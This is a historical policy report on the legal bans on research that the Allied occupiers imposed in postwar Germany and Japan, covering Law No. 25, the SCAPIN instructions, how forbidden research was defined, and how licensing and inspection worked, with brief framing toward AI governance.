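# Legal limits on dangerous research: postwar Germany and Japan, and what they suggest for AI

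## Why the Allies limited research in Germany and Japan

After the Second World War, the Allied powers occupied Germany and Japan and forbade scientists and engineers in both countries to work on certain subjects. In Germany the main law was Law No. 25 on the control of scientific research, which the four occupying powers issued together on 29 April 1946. It banned applied work on aerodynamics, rocketry and nuclear physics, among other fields, and required permission for much of the remaining research. In Japan the American-led occupation restricted aeronautics and nuclear physics through numbered instructions to the Japanese government, known as SCAPIN from the title of the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, who issued them. Most of the occupiers' bans lapsed within about ten years. By then both countries had begun to restrict themselves through constitutional clauses, treaties, statutes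 and, later, the rules of individual universities.

Governments have often banned weapons but seldom research, and hardly ever whole fields of research in countries with first-rate scientists. The Allied occupations of Germany and Japan are therefore a natural place to look for evidence on whether law could hold back the most dangerous lines of AI research while protective work continues. The obvious weakness of the comparison is that the Allies had just won a war and had troops in every large German and Japanese city, and nobody has comparable power over the companies that build AI.

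In this report, a legal mandate is a binding rule, backed by a sanction, governing what researchers may work on. Capability work is research that lets people do something they couldn't do before, such as work on a rocket engine or a more capable AI model.

### What the Allies feared

The Allies' fear began with weapons Germany had already used. From June 1944 Germany fired the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb, at London, and from September the V-2, a rocket that no defence could intercept. Both delivered little explosive compared with Allied bombers. According to government figures in Nature (1945), the flying bombs that crossed the English coast in three months carried under 6,000 tons of warhead, and the rockets that reached England in seven months carried about 1,000 tons. The Royal Air Force could drop nearly 5,000 tons in a single attack.

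Politicians worried that Germany would build more advanced versions of the V-2 rocket. Lord Vansittart, a former head of the British Foreign Office and a relentless critic of Germany, told the House of Lords on 29 May 1945 that only infantry had stopped the V-2, by overrunning its launch sites, and that this would stop working as ranges grew (Hansard, 1945). Without firm control of German science, he expected "the V10 in less than ten years".

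The Allies' other great worry was nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered in Berlin in December 1938. Edelstein, who attended the Potsdam conference as a naval aide and later advised the American Secretary of State on reparations, wrote in *Science as Reparations* (1948) that fission and the V-weapons frightened Allied leaders into drastic views of Germany's potential. An American mission code-named Alsos followed the armies into Germany to find out how far the bomb project had gone. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II*, German fission work was at about the stage American work had reached in 1940. The same search turned up a series of nerve gases that the Allies had not suspected. For anyone planning to control research, the gases were arguably more worrying than a bomb project would have been, because chemists had produced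 a new class of weapon without Allied intelligence noticing.

German chemistry was also powerful in civilian industry. Edelstein wrote that the IG Farben combine all but dominated the world's chemical and pharmaceutical industries, and its plants had supplied wartime Germany with synthetic rubber and fuel. Vansittart wanted the Allies to control or eliminate Germany's nitrate and hydrogenation plants (Hansard, 1944). Nitrates are used to make fertiliser and explosives, and hydrogenation turns coal into petrol. Such plants are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Planners used the term "war potential" for civilian industry or science that could support a war.

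The Allies' fears about Japanese science were less specific than their fears about German science. Japanese naval aircraft had opened the Pacific war by attacking Pearl Harbor, and in the Lords debate the Labour peer Lord Strabolgi passed on a report that Germany had sent submarines to Japan carrying blueprints for secret weapons and some of the Messerschmitt company's designers. American scientific intelligence officers landed in Japan right after the surrender. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the weapons research they found fell far short of what had been feared.

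The Allies could have confiscated the weapons and left research alone, but they had tried something like that after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited Germany's forces and banned it from having submarines, tanks and military aircraft, but German arms makers continued some of the work in Sweden, Spain and the Netherlands. Laboratories in Germany also survived. Beyerchen recounts in *Trends in the Twentieth-Century German Research Enterprise* that leaders of German science in the 1920s described science as a *Machtersatz*, a substitute for the power the country had lost.

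The British Cabinet's September 1945 statement on industrial disarmament was based on the idea that dismantling factories and military laboratories would make German rearmament take longer, so the Allies could step in early and with little effort. *Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2019), a study of British policy towards German science, quotes the statement. Its reasoning also applies to research in general, since a new weapon spends its first years in a laboratory.

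### Four rulers in Germany, one in Japan

The European Advisory Commission, an inter-Allied body, planned the occupation and control of Germany during the war, meeting more than eighty times between January 1944 and May 1945, according to Hansard's *Written Answers* (1945). The Allies divided the country into American, British, French and Soviet zones, each run by a commander. The four powers also met in Berlin as the Allied Control Council, which legislated for Germany as a whole when all four agreed.

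Under this arrangement, the Council passed Law No. 25, but each zone's commander made the decisions about individual laboratories there. When a member of the House of Commons asked in May 1946 whether German physicists would be allowed to do any nuclear research, the minister, John Hynd, would say only that the zone commander had to approve whatever research went ahead (Hansard, 1946). Authority could also be divided within a zone. Edelstein complained that in the American zone one bureaucracy supervised university scientists and another supervised industrial ones.

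General Douglas MacArthur governed Japan as Supreme Commander through the existing Japanese ministries, and the other Allies had little say in daily business. A handful of people set science policy, among them Harry Kelly, an American physicist who had worked on radar during the war. He arrived in January 1946 with little guidance from Washington and spent four years helping Japanese scientists reorganise their institutions. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Before Nunn-Lugar* credits Kelly with encouraging basic and applied work in every field unrelated to war, within the existing restrictions on aeronautics and nuclear physics.

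Unlike a scientist in Japan, who had no second zone to go to, a German scientist barred from working in one zone might find an employer in another, and that employer might be a rival of the power that had imposed the ban. The British gave their Research Branch, which monitored German laboratories, the further job of keeping too many scientists from leaving the British zone, especially to work for the Soviets.

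### Disarm, exploit, rebuild

Edelstein described the Allies' problem in 1945 as how to demilitarise German science, how to make its results available to the victors, and what to do with the scientists. The Allies never settled these questions. The Potsdam Agreement, their summer 1945 policy statement on Germany, called for Allied control of laboratories and research bodies connected with economic activities, but it did not specify how much science Germany should keep or who should have the results. In practice the occupiers pursued three aims at once, each with its own offices and supporters.

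Disarmament meant closing military laboratories, removing their equipment and banning the work. The Control Council even decided to dissolve the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's leading network of research institutes (Oexle, *British Roots of the Max Planck Gesellschaft*, 1995).

The Allies also wanted to exploit German science. Teams of Allied experts toured plants and laboratories, questioned staff and copied documents, and the American government published much of this material for industry to use. In 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the United States of taking ten billion dollars' worth of know-how. Edelstein disputed the charge because other Allied governments could see the material too, but conceded that American industry had gained the most from it. The Allies also wanted German specialists. O'Reagan (2014), in *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, argues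 that American, British and French policy depended on differing beliefs about how much of a technology documents could convey and how much only experienced people could pass on. In December 1945 Sir Stafford Cripps, the British trade minister, announced the recruitment of a strictly limited number of German specialists (Hansard, 1945). In March 1946 the Lord Chancellor, William Jowitt, said "I am willing to risk their being Nazis", provided they were highly skilled and had something to teach.

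The Allies' third aim was rebuilding, which eventually prevailed. The British zone cost Britain about £140 million in its first two years, and Germany would keep costing money until it could support itself. In March 1946 the four powers planned to limit German industry to about half its 1938 level. By August 1947 the planners had raised the limit, arguing that Europe could not recover without German production.

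The Allies' aims conflicted almost from the start. Banning research left scientists idle, and rival powers could then recruit them. In July 1946 a British board on scientific recruitment pointed out that Law No. 25 did not cover scientists and engineers who were out of work or outside a research establishment, and that the Russians would readily hire them. The board seriously considered locking up the most valuable experts permanently, but dropped the idea as impracticable. Bringing scientists to Britain or America kept them away from the Soviet Union, but it also removed the people best placed to rebuild German science. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society reappeared in the British zone in 1948 as the Max Planck Society.

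Hall attributes the drift from punishment to reconstruction to cost and, above all, fear of the Soviet Union. The British files support this well but are weaker evidence for French or Soviet motives, and Hall notes that the Americans accepted reconstruction later than the British did. Writing in December 1948, Edelstein likewise found American support for science in the zone meagre and the British somewhat more supportive. He also reported lavish Soviet support, but only second-hand. Still, officials did face the dilemma he described. The United States could help German science recover and risk its serving aggression again, or let skills go to waste in the west while the Soviet Union used them in the east.

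### The 1945 argument over how much to forbid

Hardly anyone in 1945 argued for leaving German science alone, but people disagreed about how much of it to forbid. Lady Apsley, a Conservative MP, made one of the most severe proposals in September 1944, when she suggested that the Allies scatter German scientists among supervised laboratories abroad and leave the German people to architecture and the "higher humanities". Henry Morgenthau, the American Treasury Secretary, wanted to strip the country of heavy industry. Strabolgi had heard a proposal that German universities teach only classics and ancient languages, and dismissed it as Utopian.

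Vansittart's plan differed from these proposals, though his tone was similar. It called for a permanent inter-Allied committee of scientists to examine German discoveries and, if necessary, prohibit Germany from using the dangerous ones. Inspectors would cover every university and industrial laboratory. Other countries would have to consent jointly before Germany could obtain a dangerous device from any of them, a provision meant to prevent a repeat of the evasions of the 1920s.

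The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane argued for lighter controls in the communist newspaper the *Daily Worker* in April 1945. He wrote that much German research had benefited everyone, even under Hitler, and that Germans would need science to take their place among civilised peoples. Biology teaching, for example, would show them that Nazi racial theory was false. He thought pure research posed no particular threat because fundamental discoveries take so long to reach practical use. He therefore proposed a ban on certain kinds of applied science, a licence requirement for any research, and periodic surprise inspections.

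The point about delay soon proved weak. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission while working on a puzzle in chemistry, and less than seven years later, four months after Haldane's article, American fission bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The case for licences and surprise inspections still holds, since an inspector can visit a pure laboratory as easily as an applied one, but the claim that fundamental research is safe to leave alone needs qualifying.

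Lord Cherwell, the physicist who answered Vansittart for the government, also objected to having a committee judge discoveries. He asked whether it should have stepped in over radio waves when James Clerk Maxwell predicted them, when Heinrich Hertz demonstrated them, or when Guglielmo Marconi put them to commercial use. He also cited an effect of ultraviolet light on charged zinc, found in the 1880s, which had led both to talking films and to instruments for measuring the speed of shells. Cherwell added that the new German weapons involved no new scientific principle and were simply good engineering. If that is right, a ban on applications would have covered those weapons, but a committee reviewing discoveries would have found no discovery to stop.

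American scientists reached a similar position. In September 1944, President Roosevelt asked for proposals to control Germany's power to make war, and the request eventually went to a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the chemist Roger Adams. The panel set out three options and recommended the least restrictive, which would ban research with military applications but otherwise let German science grow as the country recovered. Institutes would have to register their facilities and staff and open their budgets to inspection, with strict penalties for breaches. The report seems to have had little effect. Some people objected even to limits like these. The New York Times reported that Alan Valentine, president of the University of Rochester, had condemned attempts to restrict research in Germany and Japan merely because someone might misuse it.

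Hall thinks the moderate views of Haldane and Strabolgi shaped British policy at first. Law No. 25 was somewhat stricter than Haldane had wanted, since it also banned fundamental research of a wholly or primarily military nature.

### What a ban can do to research

Judging whether such a law works requires distinguishing four possible results. Researchers may ignore it and carry on in the same laboratories. The work may stop. It may continue elsewhere, under another name or for another employer, which is called leakage. Or the researchers may switch permanently to other subjects.

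An empty wind tunnel in 1947 is consistent with every one of these outcomes except open defiance. To show that researchers ignored a ban, a historian needs inspection reports or papers that the researchers kept hidden at the time. A lack of publications is not enough to show that a ban stopped research, because secret work produces no publications and a bombed, unheated laboratory without money might have stopped work under any law. Detecting leakage requires following named people, patents and contracts across borders. Detecting redirection requires career histories over many years, ideally in a comparison-group study, which estimates a rule's effect by comparing the affected people or fields with similar ones that the rule did not touch. Most of the evidence from occupied Germany and Japan is archival, which is good for learning what officials wanted but much poorer for estimating what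 would have happened without the bans.

The idea of a charter-level restriction connects the occupations with present-day proposals. This is a limit written into a founding or hard-to-amend document, such as a constitution, a treaty, a basic statute or an institution's own charter. The occupiers could drop an order as soon as their interests changed, which happened in Germany within about a year. A charter-level restriction can outlast the people who wrote it, because their successors need the majority or consent required for an amendment to change it.

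Differential progress means slowing dangerous technologies relative to those that protect against them, so that the protective ones arrive first. A ban can make this more or less likely. If forbidden work moves to a less careful employer while protective researchers stay and wait for a licence, the dangerous technology advances relative to the protective one.

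## How the bans drew the line between forbidden and permitted research

Haldane and the Adams panel had both wanted to forbid military research in Germany and let the rest go on under supervision. Committees of the Allied Control Council then had to specify which research was military. According to archival records cited in *German Scientists and Research Institutions in Allied Occupation Policy* (1982), the British member of the committee on German war potential submitted a paper on research controls in November 1945 and an appendix on permitted research in December. The four powers issued Law No. 25 in April 1946.

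The Control Council's law *Control of Scientific Research* opens with its purpose: to prohibit research for military ends, to control it in other fields where it might create war potential, and to direct it along peaceful lines. Eleven articles and four lists of subjects, called schedules, set out the rules.

### The eleven articles

Article I dissolved every technical military organisation. The Allies would destroy or remove purely military equipment and buildings, but those with a possible peacetime use could stay in service if the military government agreed.

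Most of the law's other articles depend on the distinction in Article VII between applied and fundamental research. Applied research covered putting old or new scientific knowledge to industrial use, taking the results of fundamental research to the pilot plant or engineering stage, improving an industrial process or introducing a new one, and running practical trials of new devices or preproduction models. Fundamental research was exploratory work in any field that aimed to discover new knowledge, theories, principles or laws of nature, or new compounds or materials. For example, making a few grams of a new compound to learn its properties was fundamental research, but working out how to produce it by the ton was applied research.

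Article II banned applied research "of a wholly or primarily military nature", along with all applied research on Schedule A subjects. Work on Schedule B subjects required the zone commander's prior written permission.

Article III, on fundamental research, was more lenient. It repeated the flat ban on wholly or primarily military work, but allowed other fundamental research unless it required installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military research. The drafters were evidently more worried about the facilities physicists might build than about their ideas.

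Under Article IV, all remaining research could take place only in an establishment authorised by the zone commander, such as a university, technical college, institute or company with a research unit. A scientist working alone at home therefore could not legally do research. The British board that complained about unemployed scientists in July 1946 was concerned that the law didn't stop them from taking jobs with another power.

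Article V required regular reports and advance written notice of two kinds of legal research: fundamental research on Schedule A subjects, and applied research on subjects in neither Schedule A nor Schedule B. Article VI required establishments to register their scientific and technical staff and to remove senior people who had been more than nominal Nazis. Past work on weapons was not in itself a reason for dismissal.

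Articles VIII to X made the heads of establishments and of their research units responsible for compliance, and let military government courts impose sentences from prison to hard labour for life or, in serious cases, death. Article XI brought the law into force on publication.

Put together, the articles sorted research as follows.

| Subject of the work | Applied research | Fundamental research |
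|---|---|---|
| Wholly or primarily military | Banned | Banned |
| On Schedule A | Banned | Legal after written notice |
| On Schedule B | Legal with written permission | Legal |
| On neither schedule | Legal after written notice | Legal |

The right-hand column lists work as legal on the assumption that it needed no installation of military value. Every legal project also had to be carried out in an authorised establishment.

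### What the schedules listed

Some entries on Schedule A named whole fields: applied nuclear physics, applied aerodynamics and aircraft engineering, rockets, jet propulsion and gas turbines, applied hydrodynamics (the science of moving water), and ship construction. These entries made no exception for civilian work, so the ban also covered an engineer who wanted to design a better fishing boat or use a gas turbine in a power station.

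Other entries depended on the purpose of the research. Schedule A banned applied work on electromagnetic, infra-red and acoustic radiation if the aim was to detect objects, locate vehicles, aircraft, ships, submarines or missiles, steer them remotely or automatically, or destroy living matter, except for medicine and public health. This covered radar, sonar and missile guidance without naming them. The schedule also banned all electronic methods of coding and keeping speech secret.

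Schedule B also covered radiation research for telephony and telegraphy, public broadcasting and television, finding fixed transmitters, and any other purpose that Schedule A did not ban. A team could therefore ask permission to work on locating a radio station by its signal, but could not work on locating a ship in the same way. The schedule also listed radio valves, ball and roller bearings, industrial explosives, synthetic oil, synthetic rubber, non-medical uses of radioactivity, and ammonia and methanol made by high-pressure hydrogenation. Vansittart had proposed either controlling or eliminating the hydrogenation plants, and Law No. 25 controlled the research rather than banning it.

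Schedule C listed chemicals on which all applied research was illegal: high explosives, propellants, most war gases, some rocket fuels, and highly toxic products of bacteria or plants, except those used in therapy. Schedule D listed chemicals with substantial civilian uses, such as chlorine, phosgene, nitrocellulose, liquid oxygen and activated carbon. For these, the law banned research on methods of manufacture but allowed research on methods of use, with permission. The Council gave no reason for the split, but a plausible one is that a cheaper way of making chlorine adds to a country's capacity for chemical war no matter who buys the chlorine, whereas an official can judge each proposed use separately.

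One chemical, hydrogen peroxide, appeared on both lists. It counted as a rocket fuel at concentrations above 50 per cent and as a Schedule D chemical at or below that level. This was the only numerical threshold in the schedules.

### Four projects under the law

Suppose that in 1947 a professor wanted to build a large wind tunnel, a duct in which fans blow air past a model, to study how air behaves near the speed of sound. The project would be fundamental research because its aim was knowledge, but Article III would still forbid it because a tunnel of that size would be valuable to designers of aircraft and missiles. Even a sympathetic zone commander could not approve it, since Article III contained no procedure for permission. Testing car bodies in the tunnel instead would be applied aerodynamics, which Schedule A banned. A small tunnel for students might be allowed, but the law did not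 specify what size counted as large, and a special feature such as a supersonic nozzle could disqualify a small one.

A theoretical paper on turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, is a much easier case because it is fundamental research and needs no installation. Since the subject is close to aerodynamics, the author's institute would have to file a notice describing the work and its potential uses, and could then go ahead. (Schedule A listed "applied aerodynamics", but fundamental research on an applied subject is a contradiction in terms, so Article V makes sense only if officials took the entry to mean aerodynamics in general.) The law did not restrict publication, so the author could publish the paper. Engineers in other countries could then freely use the theory to design a wing with less drag, but a German engineer who did so would be committing a crime.

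The third project is an improved radio valve, a glass tube that amplifies a signal by controlling a stream of electrons. Improving a manufactured device is applied research, and valves were on Schedule B, so the engineers would need written permission. If they said they wanted the valve for radar, Schedule A would apply and they would not get permission. If they said it was for broadcasting, the commander could agree, even though the finished valve might work just as well in a radar set. The decision therefore depended heavily on the applicant's stated purpose, which was hard to check from the valve itself. The four commanders also had no obligation to decide alike.

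The fourth project involves liquid oxygen, which was on Schedule D. Steelmakers and welders use oxygen, and the V-2 rocket used liquid oxygen to burn its alcohol fuel. A steelworks could ask permission to study the effect of oxygen in its furnaces, but it could not study a cheaper way of producing liquid oxygen. Because Law No. 25 governed research and not production, a plant that already made liquid oxygen by a known method did not break that law by continuing, as long as nobody tried to improve the method.

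The American zone used separate forms for some of these steps. Files from 1946 to 1948, which the CIA's *Research Establishments* offered on loan, contained one form for authorising an establishment and another for applied research that needed the zone commander's permission. Learning how officials decided borderline cases would require files like these, since the law shows only which questions they had to answer.

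### Where the German line was clear and where it was not

The entries that named a specific object or substance worked best, because an inspector could tell whether a laboratory was studying ball bearings or nitroglycerine, and could measure the concentration of hydrogen peroxide. But these entries also banned a good deal of harmless work, such as the fishing boat.

The most important phrase in the law, "wholly or primarily military", had no definition. Article VII defined applied research, fundamental research and research establishments, but left officials to decide whether a project was primarily military because of who paid for it, what the researchers intended or how others were likely to use the result. The Council took the same approach in a list of war material in the same gazette (Control Council, 1946). The list included drawings and designs relating to experiments or research in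 connection with war material, and it defined high explosives, as Schedule C did, as organic explosives used to fill shells and bombs. That definition works for a substance that armies have already adopted but gives little help with a new one.

Law No. 25 left a serious gap around new substances, because its definition of fundamental research expressly included the discovery of new compounds. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at IG Farben, found the first of the German nerve agents in 1936 while looking for insecticides. Had the law been in force then, his early work would arguably have been legal, because it was exploratory, had a civilian purpose, and needed only an ordinary laboratory. The bans on military research and war gases would have applied once people understood what he had found. The law could then have stopped development of the weapon, but people would already have known that such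 a weapon was possible.

The line was also unclear for nuclear work. Schedule A covered applied nuclear physics, and Schedule B covered radioactivity for non-medical purposes. Someone who wanted to use a radioactive substance to trace wear in an engine could reasonably have placed the project under either schedule, with opposite results.

Translation made things worse. The gazette printed the law in English and French side by side, and the two versions differ in places that matter:

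- In English, Article III covered installations that "would be valuable" for applied military research. In French it covered those that could serve it (*pourraient servir*), which is a lower bar.
- Article V in English required a written notification. The French text required a *requête écrite*, a written request, which implies waiting for an answer.
- Schedule C in English banned research on highly toxic products from "bacteriological or plant sources". The French translator seems to have taken "plant" to mean a factory and wrote *industrielle*, so the French text covered toxic industrial products.

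Historians have also criticised the distinction between basic and applied research itself. Kaldewey and Schauz (2018), in *Basic and Applied Research*, argue that the meanings of the two concepts were never stable but varied with time and place. They link the distinction to the "linear model" of innovation, in which basic science leads to applied science and then to technology. Scholars have been attacking that model for decades. Article VII rests on a similar picture, since its definition of applied research includes converting fundamental results into a pilot plant.

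This criticism matters less for a ban than it might seem, because an inspector may still recognise a pilot plant on sight even if the linear model may be a poor account of where technology comes from. The distinction between pure and applied research fails where one person does both at the same bench, as chemists and electronics engineers often do. It is also unclear how seriously officials took the distinction. Hall, drawing on the historian David Cassidy, notes that for many of them the difference stopped mattering in discussions of German research. He describes a British view of German science as either a tool of the Nazi war effort or a refuge from it.

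### The Japanese instructions

Occupation headquarters in Japan restricted research through a series of instructions to the Japanese government rather than a single law. The line between forbidden and permitted research differed from one instruction to the next.

SCAP (1945), the Supreme Commander's headquarters, issued the first, Directive No. 3 (SCAPIN-47), on 22 September 1945. It dealt mainly with wages, rationing and factory production. One paragraph required the Japanese government to list all laboratories and their projects since 1940, open them to inspection and report on them monthly. A single clause banned research, and it covered only work aimed at the "mass separation" of uranium-235 from uranium, or of any other unstable radioactive element. Uranium-235 is the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

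Even this short clause has two readings. "Mass separation" can mean separation in bulk, which is how Tanaka (2013) translates it into Japanese in *Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy*. Physicists also use the phrase for sorting atoms by mass, which they do with minute samples. A small laboratory experiment was legal on the first reading but a breach on the second.

Aeronautics got much harsher treatment. On 18 November 1945, in SCAPIN-301, SCAP (1945) ordered the Japanese government to abolish every body concerned with civil aviation, apart from activities that the Supreme Commander had specifically authorised, and to forbid anyone to own an aircraft or an aeronautical research facility, "including working models". The order's next paragraph banned research and experiments in aeronautical science, aerodynamics and any other subject related to aircraft or balloons,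 with no exemption for fundamental research. It also banned teaching these subjects, whereas Germany's Law No. 25 did not restrict teaching. A professor who could have written on turbulence in Germany could have done so safely in Japan only when writing about subjects such as water pipes or the weather, and could not have lectured there on the flow of air over a wing.

The staff memorandum attached to SCAPIN-301 gives the reason for abolishing aviation companies and public bodies. Washington's policy was that Japan would have no civil aviation, and headquarters wanted to prevent anyone from re-creating the organisations. The memorandum gives no separate reason for banning lectures on aerodynamics. That ban seems to have been included with the rest of the order without its own justification, and perhaps some of the widest research bans come about this way.

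SCAPIN-494 applied only to the Electrotechnical Laboratory. On 24 December 1945 SCAP (1945) allowed the laboratory to operate but prohibited six lines of research there: television, countermeasures against radio and radar, multi-channel communication using pulsed signals, electronic proximity devices, speech scramblers, and electronic code and cipher systems. Most of these have an obvious military use. A proximity device, for instance, can set off a shell near its target.

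Television was an unusual case, and the rules for it differed between Germany and Japan. In Germany, applied research on television services was a Schedule B subject, legal with permission, and fundamental work on the underlying physics was legal without it. In Japan, SCAPIN-494 banned television research of every kind, but only at the Electrotechnical Laboratory, and it gave no reason. Officials may have been thinking of the skills involved, since television and radar both used cathode-ray tubes and pulse circuits. But it is hard to find a theory of war potential that explains why the Japanese rule was stricter than the German one yet applied to only one laboratory.

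Headquarters staff conceded in a March 1946 memorandum that there had been "no clear cut policy concerning research". That May, SCAPIN-984 (SCAP, 1946) amended Directive No. 3 to let any institution that filed its reports do research and teaching to extend scientific and technical knowledge, except where the work was directed towards "warlike activities". The instruction did not define that term. Three years later, SCAPIN-47/1 (SCAP, 1949) kept the same formula but required laboratories to ask about projects in a "doubtful category" in a separate letter. This was a sensible addition, because a rule that officials cannot make precise is easier to follow if researchers can get an answer before they start.

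### How the nuclear wording changed

SCAPIN-47 matched the advice of Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had led a mission to investigate Japanese wartime research. Tanaka recounts that on 20 September 1945 Compton recommended allowing Japan to do fundamental nuclear physics, under constant inspection and other conditions, but not to separate radioactive materials on a large scale. On 17 October the physicist Yoshio Nishina, who had led Japan's wartime atomic research, got permission to run his cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments.

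Two weeks later the American Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered headquarters to permit no research at all on "atomic energy and related matters", and in November American forces destroyed the country's cyclotrons. Another order in December kept the research ban and told headquarters not to make it public. From then on, the published rule was much narrower than the one the occupiers meant to enforce. Staff in Tokyo concluded in March 1946 that SCAPIN-47 could not be interpreted broadly enough to cover the secret orders, so in practice they had to rely on Japanese scientists to avoid research they had not been told was banned.

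On 9 August 1946 the United States proposed that the Far Eastern Commission, the eleven-nation body that set occupation policy for Japan, allow fundamental nuclear research and teaching there, as Law No. 25 did in Germany. Earlier historians saw this as amends for destroying Japan's cyclotrons. Tanaka thinks other motives mattered at least as much. Washington wanted a rule that it could publish and that other governments would share responsibility for. Officials also saw no good reason to be stricter with Japan than with Germany, where wartime bomb research had gone much further.

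The Australian Embassy in Washington (1946) reported on 4 September that Australia had strongly opposed the proposal, with support from New Zealand, India and France. The American delegate could not say why his government had made the proposal, and withdrew it six days later.

The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's revised draft, *Appendix "B" of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946), copied both paragraphs of Article III of Law No. 25 almost word for word, inserting "in the field of atomic energy". It also copied the German definition of fundamental research, but added limits that the German law lacked. Japan could produce fissionable material only in "minute quantities" for fundamental research or teaching, and could separate isotopes only in "minute quantities" for fundamental research. It could not develop atomic energy for weapons or war industries, or build power plants that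 it might easily convert to warlike purposes.

The Soviet delegate answered that the German precedent did not apply, because the four powers had adopted Law No. 25 before the United Nations began negotiating international control of atomic energy. According to Tanaka, the Soviets suspected that the Americans wanted to draw Japan into American atomic research. The Chinese delegation recalled that the Japanese army had experimented on Chinese prisoners, and argued that even fundamental research was dangerous in such hands. Washington had a veto but decided that reaching an agreement mattered more than its terms.

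A subcommittee of Australia, China and the United States wrote the replacement. The text, which the Australian Embassy in Washington (1947) cabled home on 10 January, banned all atomic energy research in Japan, both fundamental and applied, and any construction for using that energy. Japan could mine and process radioactive materials only under supervision and for authorised purposes, such as radium for medicine. The Commission adopted the text unanimously on 30 January 1947.

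Under the new rule, officials no longer had to decide whether a nuclear experiment was fundamental or whether its equipment had military value, the hardest question in the German text. But the rule did not define where the field of atomic energy ended. Much of nuclear physics has no bearing on releasing energy, and the Commission did not say whether the ban covered, for example, studies of how a nucleus emits gamma rays. Headquarters in Tokyo disliked the decision, avoided issuing a new instruction to carry it out, and again asked Washington, without success, to let fundamental research resume.

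### Can anyone tell peaceful research from military research?

The Australian government argued most bluntly against trying to draw a line. On 19 December 1946 the Department of External Affairs (1946) told its embassy in Washington that "any endeavour to distinguish between peaceful and warlike ends" of fundamental research was unrealistic, and that Japan should do no atomic research at all. It also attacked the test the Americans had borrowed from Article III. It predicted that rules about the size or construction of installations would have only short-term value, because new discoveries would lead to less elaborate methods of production.

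Hall quotes a September 1945 report on Germany in which the Deputy Chiefs of Staff and the German Science and Industry Committee, a British planning body, warned that a "purely restrictive policy will not achieve the desired ends". They thought total control would create unrest and resentment among the scientists whose cooperation the occupiers most needed. Instead, they favoured firm prohibitions in certain fields of military significance and no restriction on peaceful work. By the time Law No. 25 came out, the British Research Branch was arguing that control should also mean giving German scientists good conditions for the right kind of research.

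Headquarters staff in Tokyo made similar points about nuclear physics. Tanaka reports an argument in their files that forbidding fundamental research only gave Japanese physicists an obstacle to overcome, whereas if the occupiers allowed it, the shortage of materials would prevent most of it anyway. That argument reads like a rationalisation, but the staff did have too few people to police a total ban, and they did depend on goodwill, since the secret ban could hardly work without it.

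These positions conflict less than they appear to. The Australians were right that nobody can tell from a piece of fundamental research whether its purpose is peaceful or warlike, and the British were right that a controller who forbids everything loses the cooperation that control depends on. The choice between them depends on whether some later step between the discovery and the weapon is slow and conspicuous enough for an inspector to catch. The atomic bomb had such a step in 1946, because making the material took enormous plants, which Japan had no chance of building unnoticed. The corresponding step for a nerve agent was much smaller.

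The Australian prediction about installations was correct. In the following decades, engineers developed the gas centrifuge, which separates uranium isotopes in much smaller buildings and with far less electricity than the American wartime plants needed. A rule based on installation size would eventually have permitted it. The "minute quantities" limit in the rejected American draft would have remained effective longer, because a bomb needs kilograms of fissile material whichever machine produces it.

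## Licences, reports, inspections and the destruction of equipment

However the Allies worded their bans, they had to find out what German and Japanese scientists were doing, and they had few people who could judge a physics experiment by looking at it. So in both countries they required laboratories to describe their work in writing and sent inspectors to some of them. In a few cases they removed the equipment or abolished the institution. Two laboratories that worked on television, one in Berlin and one in Tokyo, show how the routine controls operated.

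### A television engineer in Berlin

Johannes Schunack ran a laboratory for television apparatus in the Friedenau district, in the American sector of Berlin. The catalogue of laboratory reports that the CIA circulated in November 1951 lists no other researcher there. Law No. 25 required authorisation even for a laboratory this small, and written permission for applied research on television.

American regulations divided these duties among ten kinds of document. Besides applying for authorisation and permission, the head of a laboratory filed a general notification about the establishment. He listed its rooms, plant and apparatus, kept a register of staff and sent in a personal sheet on each of them. Two more documents described any purely military buildings and equipment. Every four months he had to report the research done and give notice of what he proposed to start. If Schunack had broken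 the rules, he would have answered for it personally in a military government court.

Each report carried a code number from the Military Security Board. Stamm-Kuhlmann recounts in *Deutsche Forschung und internationale Integration 1945-1955* that the Board controlled research until 1955 on behalf of the Allied High Commission, the western powers' supervisory body in West Germany. Schunack's number was 144 in the Berlin series, and Bavaria, Württemberg-Baden and Hesse had their own series, so the Americans were probably collecting papers from well over a hundred establishments.

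Most of these establishments did work of no military importance. The thirty private laboratories in the American sector of Berlin included one that made fingernail preparations, one that extracted cellulose from papyrus and one that pressed oil from cherry stones. The public materials-testing office studied how to build with rubble. A few entries came closer to the forbidden subjects. Justus Petri, a physicist with no listed colleagues, worked on theoretical atomic physics and meteorology, and mathematicians at the University of Berlin were solving the equations of viscous fluids, which engineers need to calculate the drag on a ship or a wing. Both projects were presumably legal as fundamental research, but officials could learn of them only by collecting papers from every establishment.

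The staff registers also let officials follow people, and files that began as a check on forbidden research became a directory of German scientists for American intelligence. The catalogue records that one Berlin mathematician had lost his post in March 1947 and that a chemist had died in August 1948. The compilers noted beside dozens of names that they had no biographical data, which suggests that they had looked each person up.

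### Enforcement in the zones

Each military governor enforced Law No. 25 in his own zone. O'Reagan, drawing mainly on Cassidy's study of the control of German science, argues that this meant the zones could diverge. Roger Adams, who went to Germany as a consultant in November 1945, thought nearly every American agency was handling science badly. The only one he considered well organised was the Field Information Agency, Technical, whose job was to collect German know-how.

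In the British zone, the Research Branch shared its monitoring with the Scientific and Technical Intelligence Branch, which worked much like an ordinary intelligence service and gathered information on all research there, particularly research related to weapons. A Scientific Committee for Germany, composed of senior British experts, advised the government. Hall describes the duties of these bodies but gives no staff numbers.

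British officials had concluded early on that they could not monitor all German research. According to Stamm-Kuhlmann, their experts thought that trying to monitor all of it, pure and applied, "would tend to defeat its own object". On 8 November 1945 Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, signed a Cabinet paper that took the same line as the British planners had in September and recommended giving research outside the dangerous fields "free play". When the four powers agreed on Law No. 25 the following April, the British were surprised at how easily their approach had prevailed.

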